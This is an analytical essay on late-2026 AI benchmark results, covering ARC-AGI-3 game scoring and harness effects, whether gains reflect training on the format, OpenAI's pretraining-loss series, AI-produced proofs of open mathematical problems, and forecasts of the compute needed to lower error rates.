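By then the puzzle format had probably become familiar to the models. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process until the new puzzles include something similar to almost every puzzle in the hidden sets. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 3 for green and 6 for magenta in its reasoning, which matches the standard ARC colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The model must have seen ARC data in training, as the puzzles have been online since 2019. But it could have learned the colour code without practising on millions of puzzles, so this evidence can't show how much of the score came from practice.

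### The games and how ARC Prize scores them

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of short games instead of puzzles. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no explanation of the controls or the goal and have to discover both by trying things and watching the screen. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game called cd82, in which players have to discover that they can rotate a container and pour paint from it, and that matching a target with the paint wins the level.

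The designers used an idea from compression to keep the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program that could play both was at most half the combined length of two separate programs, one for each game.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use largely different mechanics, because ARC Prize had concluded that hidden puzzles in the same style as public ones no longer tested generalisation well. Official scores exclude the public games.

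Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least some untrained people can complete each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would have scored only 48%.

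A model's score for each level it completes depends on how many actions it took:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions to complete a level and the model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions it gets 25%. A level the model doesn't complete scores zero, and a cap limits the reward for using fewer actions than people. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

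The formula penalises trial and error, but it also makes scores hard to interpret. A model that completed every level would score 7.8% if it took about 3.6 times as many actions as people, 30.2% at 1.8 times and 62.7% at 1.26 times. Another model could score 40% in a five-level game by playing the first three levels as efficiently as people and then failing the fourth. A fourfold rise in the score therefore does not mean the model can solve four times as many problems.

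The human standard has also become easier to meet. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the standard at launch was the second-best of ten players. It is now the median player among those who completed the level. The change can't explain much of the later progress, because the launch models still scored 0.5% or less after ARC Prize first relaxed the standard in April.

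### From below 1% to above 80% in nine months

The table shows results on the semi-private games. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the provider's harness uses a company's own tools for managing a long conversation. The Claude Opus 4.8 score comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which reports on the results that ARC Prize published on 4 December.

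| Model | Time | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December | 81.2% | |

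At launch, every model averaged less than a tenth of the 6.7% that a model would score on a five-level game by completing only the first, deliberately easy level as efficiently as a person. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored more than 90% on both sets of grid puzzles when it scored 7.8% on the games. The coverage argument predicts roughly this result when a new format replaces a familiar one. But within months, models closed most of the gap on hidden games whose mechanics mostly differ from those of the public games.

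GPT-6 Astra also beat most of the human players. With its provider's harness and at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that a frontier model tends to play about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game. Previously, ARC Prize had expected models that could complete the games to still need far more exploration than people.

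### How the harness changes the score

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same trained model, so training compute does not explain the 37-point difference between them. The difference comes mainly from what the model can keep in memory.

The official harness that OpenAI examined in July discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most about 42 screens fit. A late level can take a person 50 actions, so a model could lose access to its first experiments before finishing the level.

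OpenAI changed both settings, using a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. The changes appear to have nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, so the 38.3% can't be compared with the model's 7.8% on the official leaderboard. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on hidden games.

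Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point, and ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. This distinction matters because a harness can contain its designers' own solution to a game. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in an early trial, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

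More reasoning can partly make up for lost memory. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the provider's harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. With the standard harness, the model did better without extra reasoning (35.2%) than at the low setting. It may have done its thinking in its visible reply when extra reasoning was off, and that harness keeps visible replies.

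The standard harness therefore understates how well these models can play unfamiliar games, at least when they can retain their earlier work. But memory doesn't account for the whole improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier games with retained reasoning and summaries, while GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% on the harder ones with similar help. Something about the newer model's training must have made a large difference.

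### Better reasoning or training for the format

ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logic, which let the model explore and plan more independently, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize pointed to the notes GPT-6 Astra kept while playing as a sign of better reasoning. The model reduced each game to objects, coordinates and rules in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening one mechanism on the screen. When it could run programs, it wrote a solver for a maze game, then added a model of the guards' movements and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalisation, though not general intelligence.

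We would expect notes like these from a player who works out a game's rules. They don't show how the model learned to do this, and its developers may have trained it on very similar games. ARC-AGI-3's format was public by the time Anthropic finished Opus 5, and The Decoder considers it plausible that the company paid people to label useful moves and recoveries from mistakes, then used RL to reward the model for both. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement.

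Guanghan Ning tested this suspicion with his own private games. In July, he found that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move when a puzzle used common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game might be an isolated case, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had still improved across his games as a whole.

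*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a fuller comparison, followed in September. It describes games in which the player draws a path across a grid, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. After a wrong attempt, the game highlights the cells that broke a rule. There are 17 private games with 20 levels each. The first five levels introduce the rules on small grids, and the later ones mostly test planning. The researchers ran every model five times per game in the same harness, which gave the model the grid as text and stored its guesses about the rules. They scored the results with ARC-AGI-3's squared score and used members of their own team as the human reference.

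| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 23.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20 | 36.4 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | 11.3 |

The paper's headline figure, which comes from the first five levels, seems to cast doubt on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 20 times as much as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 but only about a third more on Witness, and GPT-6 Astra scored below Opus 5. One would expect this pattern if much of the progress came from training for a particular format.

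Over all 20 levels, however, the five models finish in the same order as on ARC-AGI-3, and Opus 5's score is five times Opus 4.8's. The three lowest scores are too close to rank with confidence, but the difference between the older and newer models is clear. GPT-6 Astra completed 10 of its 85 runs, Opus 5 completed two and Opus 4.8 none. So the newer models improved on games that their developers had never seen, most clearly on the later levels, where the player already knows the rules and has to plan longer paths. They improved less at discovering rules quickly, which is closer to what solving an unfamiliar problem requires.

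Ning and colleagues also gave some models the rules. On eight public games, this raised Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8, and Opus 5 solved all five introductory levels in every run. Some of the increase came from no longer having to use moves for experiments, but Opus 5 could clearly apply the rules, and its main difficulty was finding them. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, improved only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it had trouble applying rules even when it was given them. The two models differ in much more than size, but the result suggests that as models get stronger, they become reliable at applying new rules before they become reliable at discovering them.

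Training on a format can also improve performance outside it. When the researchers used RL to train Qwen3.8-27B on 22 other games, its score on the private ones rose from 2.1 to 5.4, although none of the private games' rules had appeared in training. The model started so low because it played without extended reasoning. It also gained an average of 4.1 points on four unrelated tests of discovering rules. The same training did not improve a 9-billion-parameter model. If Anthropic or OpenAI trained on ARC-like games, their models may therefore have learned something general as well as something specific to the format. The transfer was small, and no public experiment shows how large it would be with a frontier company's resources.

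### Small and specialised systems

Small models can also solve many of the grid puzzles with much less training compute than frontier models use. Cognizant trained a 75-million-parameter transformer from scratch on ARC data that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with two attempts at each. Training and answering took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip that can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the usual precision. The total was therefore at most roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 40,000 times less than Chinchilla's training compute.

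The network suits the puzzles unusually well because its designers built in information about two-dimensional position and trained it on many altered versions of each example. On ARC-AGI-2, where the rules are more complex, the same approach solved only about 17% of the puzzles. Faisal reports that another small model, with 76 million parameters, later reached 35.69% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, a 2025 entrant described on ARC Prize's competition page, solved between about 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with no pretraining.

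Some solvers don't use a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger search for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, and use hand-written pattern detectors to decide which programs to try. Their solver got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's neural network, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The solver is a practical version of the compression argument, except that people chose the kind of program and the search looks for short ones directly.

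The strongest specialised system is Yi-Chia Chen's, which won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It ran without internet access and used open-source AI, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Three other teams passed 85%. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.4 points behind. Both scores are close to those of the best commercial models with the standard harness, though the competition has its own hidden games and lets teams design their software for them.

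An offline program may still have taken a lot of compute to create. If it starts from an open pretrained model, it relies on the compute used for pretraining, and if it learns from puzzles that a larger model generated or solved, it also benefits from that model's training. The 91.25% result therefore shows how little compute a finished system needs to answer, but is much weaker evidence of how much training went into it. Models that began from random parameters are better evidence on this, and they remain far behind on ARC-AGI-2.

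All of these systems also rely on people who knew the format, and in Chollet's terms, knowledge that a designer builds in doesn't count as intelligence in the system. For example, the winner of ARC-AGI-3's 2025 preview competition was a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, while frontier models were still below 1% on the full test eight months later. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the network succeeded by trying as many actions as possible in the hope of hitting on a winning combination. It had learned to search efficiently in games of this type, which no one would expect to help with algebra.

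These results weaken the link between high scores and scale. A network with 75 million parameters can solve most of ARC-AGI-1 after an afternoon of training on the format, so a large model's success on the grid puzzles doesn't prove that it has acquired general methods. The results don't prove that large models lack such methods either. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 can also program and do mathematics, so a general method would be far more useful to them than to a network that only solves puzzles.

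### What follows when training compute is secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published the training compute of the models in these comparisons, so outsiders can't plot ARC-AGI scores against it. GPT-6 Astra came out within about two months of GPT-5.6 Sol's test and did far better. It may have had much more pretraining, more RL, better-chosen problems or all of these. Estimating its total compute wouldn't separate these causes, because the total would include both practice on ARC-like games and general pretraining.

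The only hint about the effect of model size comes from Witness, where Qwen3.8-27B scored 6.4 on the first five levels and Qwen-3.8-Max, presumably a much larger model from the same generation, scored 6.9. The difference is well within the variation between runs, so extra parameters apparently did little to help models at this level of ability discover rules. But both models were weak, and the experiment in which Qwen3.8-27B received the rules suggests that they had more basic problems than discovering rules.

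Models that still rely on large-scale pretraining can now infer new rules from a few examples and learn games without instructions, with the help of post-training, long reasoning and a memory of their own work. This rules out two claims that sceptics could once make. In 2024, they could cite five years of ARC-AGI-1 scores to argue that language models would never infer new rules from a few examples, and in March 2026 they could say the same about games without instructions. The record also doesn't support the claim that pretraining alone would be enough, since scores stayed low for years while models had to answer in one go.

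Faisal reports that ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The first scores should be the most informative, because models finished before the release won't have trained on its format. If models that have mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games score near zero again at first, even with a good memory, that would suggest much of their skill was specific to that kind of game. A high first score would be better evidence of general methods than a gain of a few more points on ARC-AGI-3.

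## Pretraining loss and solutions to open mathematical problems

OpenAI doesn't disclose how much compute it uses for training, but in November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Scaling laws relate loss to compute, so these figures are the most direct public evidence of how pretraining has progressed at a frontier company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the accompanying post that new abilities emerge as the loss falls. His main recent example was a model that began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics.

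### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI measures how well each base model predicts the next token in a sample of the company's own code. Hindustan Times describes the sample as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training. Pachocki gives the results as log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is the number of equally likely tokens that would make the choice equally hard:

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

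The table converts his figures and adds one that Microsoft published for its own model on the same code.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | New ability, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| GPT-5.2 | Close to GPT-4 | | |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.3 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Close to MAI-2 Base | | |
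| Unnamed OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

The differences in loss are larger than they look because they apply to every token. Over a typical stretch of 100 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the actual code about three million times the probability that GPT-4 did (e^(100 × 0.15)). Code is more predictable than prose, so we can't compare these losses with Chinchilla's 1.97 on ordinary text.

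Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the irreducible loss for this code. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of GPT-4's reducible loss if the irreducible loss is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3.

According to Pachocki, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL then bring them out. For example, GPT-4 could already make good use of a chain of thought, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and solutions began to arrive one after another once it switched to the model with a pretraining loss of 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which.

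### Whether lower loss explains the new abilities

For most of the period, OpenAI's models got much better at reasoning with hardly any change in loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses, although only GPT-5.5 was a reasoning model.

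Test scores from those years fit his conclusion. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best reasoning models gained about 7 points in the eight months between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, while models without extended reasoning gained about 6 points a year.

Pachocki accepts that a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. He can still maintain that GPT-4 had the ability all along and that later training only brought it out, but this makes his claim very hard to refute, because any gain without a lower loss can count as an ability the base model already had. The RL experiments partly support him, because pretraining determined where RL could get started. But they also suggest that RL can teach a model to combine skills in ways it couldn't before.

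The evidence for a loss threshold near 0.76 is thin. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten open problems from an early version of its Astra model. One was the existence of non-sofic groups, which are, roughly, systems of symmetries that finite ones can't approximate. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. Sol's base model has a loss of about 0.82. People who tried Sol on this problem had the advantage of knowing that a model could solve it, but at least one of the ten problems seems to have been within reach of an earlier model that nobody had asked to solve it.

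Training after the base model also matters for research problems. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians set ten of them in a test called First Proof. Models including GPT-5.2 Pro offered confident proofs of all ten, and two held up, according to The Sociable. OpenAI also tried a model that was in the middle of a training run meant to make its reasoning more rigorous. It solved two problems at first and, by the company's own estimate, at least three more as training went on. If this stage was RL, as seems likely, the model got better at research mathematics while its pretraining loss stayed the same. (OpenAI's staff worked alongside experts during the attempt, so the model may have had some help.)

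The most impressive mathematical results came after the loss fell sharply in 2026, so Pachocki may well be right that better pretraining contributed. But the data points are few, and nearly everything else about the models improved over the same years. Pachocki also says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so he matched them up afterwards.

The series provides even less information about compute. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI that helped with the research. A better training algorithm can lower the loss without extra compute, and outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from compute and how much from better algorithms.

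### Objections to the measure

A model's loss per token depends on its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a file of code is 1,000 tokens long with an old tokenizer and 950 with a new one. A total loss of 910 on the file is 0.91 per token with the old tokenizer and 0.96 with the new one, although the predictions are equally good. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If it doesn't, models could have improved somewhat in the years when the graph is flat.

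The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, noting that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The tokenizer changed years before the steep fall in 2026, so that change is unlikely to explain the fall.

Measuring loss only on code creates another problem. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. Newer models could have the same problem to a lesser degree, since if OpenAI added more code to the training data, the loss on code would fall even if the model got no better at anything else. The sample is also everyday company code, which probably resembles much of the training data, so the loss mostly measures in-distribution performance.

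PYMNTS contrasts the proposal with a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) made this argument ten months before OpenAI's post. It shows that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an average loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has an average loss of 0.70, because confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Choosing the model with the lower loss would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

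Veličković and colleagues also proved that if a transformer of a certain kind predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. This is a good reason not to use perplexity to choose between similar models. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common in real text, so it is weaker evidence against Pachocki's claim about a large fall in average loss.

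Microsoft responded with a measurement of its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's code, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the figures are comparable. For other companies, he suggested dividing the loss by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = (loss per token / ln 2) / average bytes per token

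If a token averages four bytes, MAI-2's loss is about 0.3 bits per byte. Microsoft's figure also allows a better test of Pachocki's claim. If loss largely determines ability, MAI-2 and Sol should do about equally well on unfamiliar problems after similar post-training.

### Open problems as an out-of-distribution test

An open problem is a good out-of-distribution (OOD) test for a model only if no solution exists that could be in the training data, and some problems listed as open have already been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he didn't know about, as Olson recounts in *Най-новият "пробив" на OpenAI се оказа отрезвяващ провал*. When an AI system from Harmonic proved a version of another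 Erdős problem soon afterwards, Bloom noted that the proof was short and fairly easy and might have been in the training data, according to UDN's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025).

This is much less of a risk with famous problems, because experts would know about a complete published solution. Such a problem is unfamiliar in the sense that nobody has put together a complete argument, but the training data do contain partial results and methods, and a model may have been trained on many of them.

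### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. The prompt included the instruction that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it".

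One result concerns multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps, and researchers had slowly reduced the exponent to about 2.37. The model reduced it to 2.25. Another manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip of the complex plane, whereas earlier proofs covered only a region that narrows toward zero width. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a person who did this would certainly win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

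The model made progress on roughly 9% of the problems, with 372 results from about 4,000. This figure can't be compared with earlier models' error rates, because it mixes full solutions with partial ones and depends on how hard the problems were. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed on. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some mathematicians suspect the model chose some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised or went against what experts expected. If so, it may have favoured questions it could answer.

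OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one undermined the other two, and it revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so errors are most likely in the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of those results to be correct or fixable.

The solutions vary more in importance than in correctness. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and considered only seven relevant.

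### How much people directed the work

OpenAI says that nearly every result in the October release came from one agent responding to one prompt. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can run the model themselves, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI also lists exceptions to its standard procedure, including the work on the zeta function, where people edited the text.

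The same model had needed far more resources a month earlier for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI ran a large swarm of agents on it for about 88 hours, reportedly at a cost of millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. Unpublished human work is harder to rule out as a source than anything in a public dataset.

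Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, then proved the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. He had prepared for the problem for years, and the main work lasted from 6 October to 16 November. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he chose promising directions and Claude developed the arguments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

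People seem to have contributed least to the proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none. Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with the discovery and names it as author of the 70-page paper, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI published its own proof about six hours later, and RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the approaches partly differ.

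Progress on computing the permanent was very fast. One of OpenAI's ten results in August was that it takes at least on the order of n² log log n additions and multiplications, barely more than n². Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that this result excited him the most of the ten. The November proofs show that no fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰, is enough.

### What was new in the Riemann proof

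Alpöge has published a 17-million-line Lean proof and a four-page statement, but no conventional explanation yet. The statement is therefore the main source of information about which ideas were new.

Most of the named ingredients are old. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) lists determinants, divisibility calculations and theta lifts among them. A theta lift carries one kind of highly symmetric function over to a different group of symmetries, and number theorists have used them for decades. The overall approach also had a precedent. Newsbricks' *Anthropic Claude Solved the 167-Year-Old Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge says he guided Claude towards an approach that resembles a simpler mathematical setting. He probably means function fields, where mathematicians proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in the twentieth century.

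The proof's novelty appears to lie in how it combines these methods. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the breakthrough to 15 November, when several existing methods came together, and reports that Alpöge credits Claude with important ideas for combining them. One idea was to use a chain of theta lifts whose length is the square root of a quantity X. Such a choice can decide whether an argument works, but we can't judge how original it was without the rest of the proof.

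Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics involved. The Fields medallist James Maynard has said that no person fully understands the proof yet, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof may contain a new concept that nobody has recognised, or a very long series of standard steps. Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, comparing the two proofs could help show which ideas the problem required.

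### Beyond the data or a recombination of it

The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). By Alpöge's account, the proof fits the second description better. People who say that AI only recombines known methods may therefore be right about this proof, but by Tao's standard such a recombination would still be an achievement.

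The proofs in complexity theory may be more than one-off combinations of known methods. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of the new results share a framework from the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions), and describes this as a sign that AI is creating general mathematical tools. A framework that solves several problems is closer to a new method. But researchers had been trying to prove Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, with geometry since the early 2000s, so the general direction wasn't new.

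After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that using open problems as benchmarks could shut down lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. Their concern is mainly about the loss to mathematics, and it is compatible with the models reasoning well, since a proof can be correct even if nobody learns from it.

In the terms used for the smaller experiments, these results are examples of compositional generalisation and, given the size of the proofs, of very long chains of reasoning. They are strong evidence against the strict form of the coverage argument, which holds that a model only interpolates. But they don't show that models can invent fundamental concepts, and they provide little evidence about the effect of scale alone, because post-training and the compute spent on each problem changed along with pretraining.

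The ability to solve open mathematical problems may not extend to other fields. *Understanding AI* suggests that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Computers can check proofs, so developers can use reinforcement learning to reward correct ones and discard failed attempts. In other sciences, confirming a good idea can take decades. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of planets circling the sun at first made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older one. A training procedure that rewarded theories for fitting the observations of the time would have favoured Ptolemy's model.

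## Forecasts of the compute and data needed

Forecasters can estimate the compute needed to reach a target error rate by extending the curve of how error has fallen with training compute. For unfamiliar problems, these estimates are very uncertain because they depend on the slope of the curve and on how much of the error more compute can't remove, and researchers can't yet measure either well.

### From an error rate to a compute requirement

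Suppose a model gets 40% of some kind of unfamiliar problem wrong, and its developers want to bring this down to 2.5%. That takes four halvings. If error halves with every tenfold increase in compute, they need 10⁴, or 10,000, times the compute. If it halves only with every hundredfold increase, they need 100⁴, or 100 million, times. More generally, if error falls as compute to the power −b,

increase in compute = (current error / target error)^(1/b)

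The current error here is 16 times the target, and the two slopes correspond to a b of about 0.30 and 0.15. Since b is in the exponent, a small error in measuring it greatly changes the estimate of the compute required. Suppose the forecaster estimates b from two models, the second trained with ten times the compute of the first. On separate sets of 400 problems, the first model gets 80% wrong and the second gets 40% wrong. Sampling error alone then gives b a 95% range of about 0.24 to 0.36, so the compute required could be anywhere from 2,300 to 83,000 times the present amount.

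Irreducible error can make an even bigger difference. If scaling can't remove 2 of the 40 points, the rest has to shrink from 38 points to 0.5, a factor of 76 instead of 16. With the steeper slope, that takes about 1.8 million times as much compute, instead of 10,000 times. If 3 points are irreducible, no amount of compute is enough. Nobody could detect a floor of 2 or 3 points from models that still get 40% of the problems wrong.

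Performance on some tasks, like those in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), improves only after a model's loss falls below a threshold. Until then, performance is flat, so a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate and might conclude that scaling doesn't help.

Forecasting works better on ordinary benchmarks. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a power law directly to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. They found that this extrapolates better than predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss. But both methods assume that the relationship between scale and test scores in earlier models will roughly hold for the next one.

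### Predicting unfamiliar problems from loss

Forecasters are best at predicting the results of pretraining. Lang (2026), in *Kempner Institute Co-Director's ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort*, describes work in which a very simple mathematical model accurately predicted the outcome of pretraining runs. In-distribution loss is less reliable for predicting other outcomes. For instance, if a developer replaces some web text in the training data with mathematics, the model may get worse at predicting web text but better at solving problems.

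In May 2026, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, proposed measuring loss on text made for the purpose. They build it in four steps:

1. A language model reads benchmark questions and lists the concepts and kinds of reasoning they need.
2. A search program finds passages about each concept in a large collection of web text.
3. A second language model discards passages that are only weakly related.
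4. The first model rewrites the rest as new questions, analyses and solutions at several levels of difficulty.

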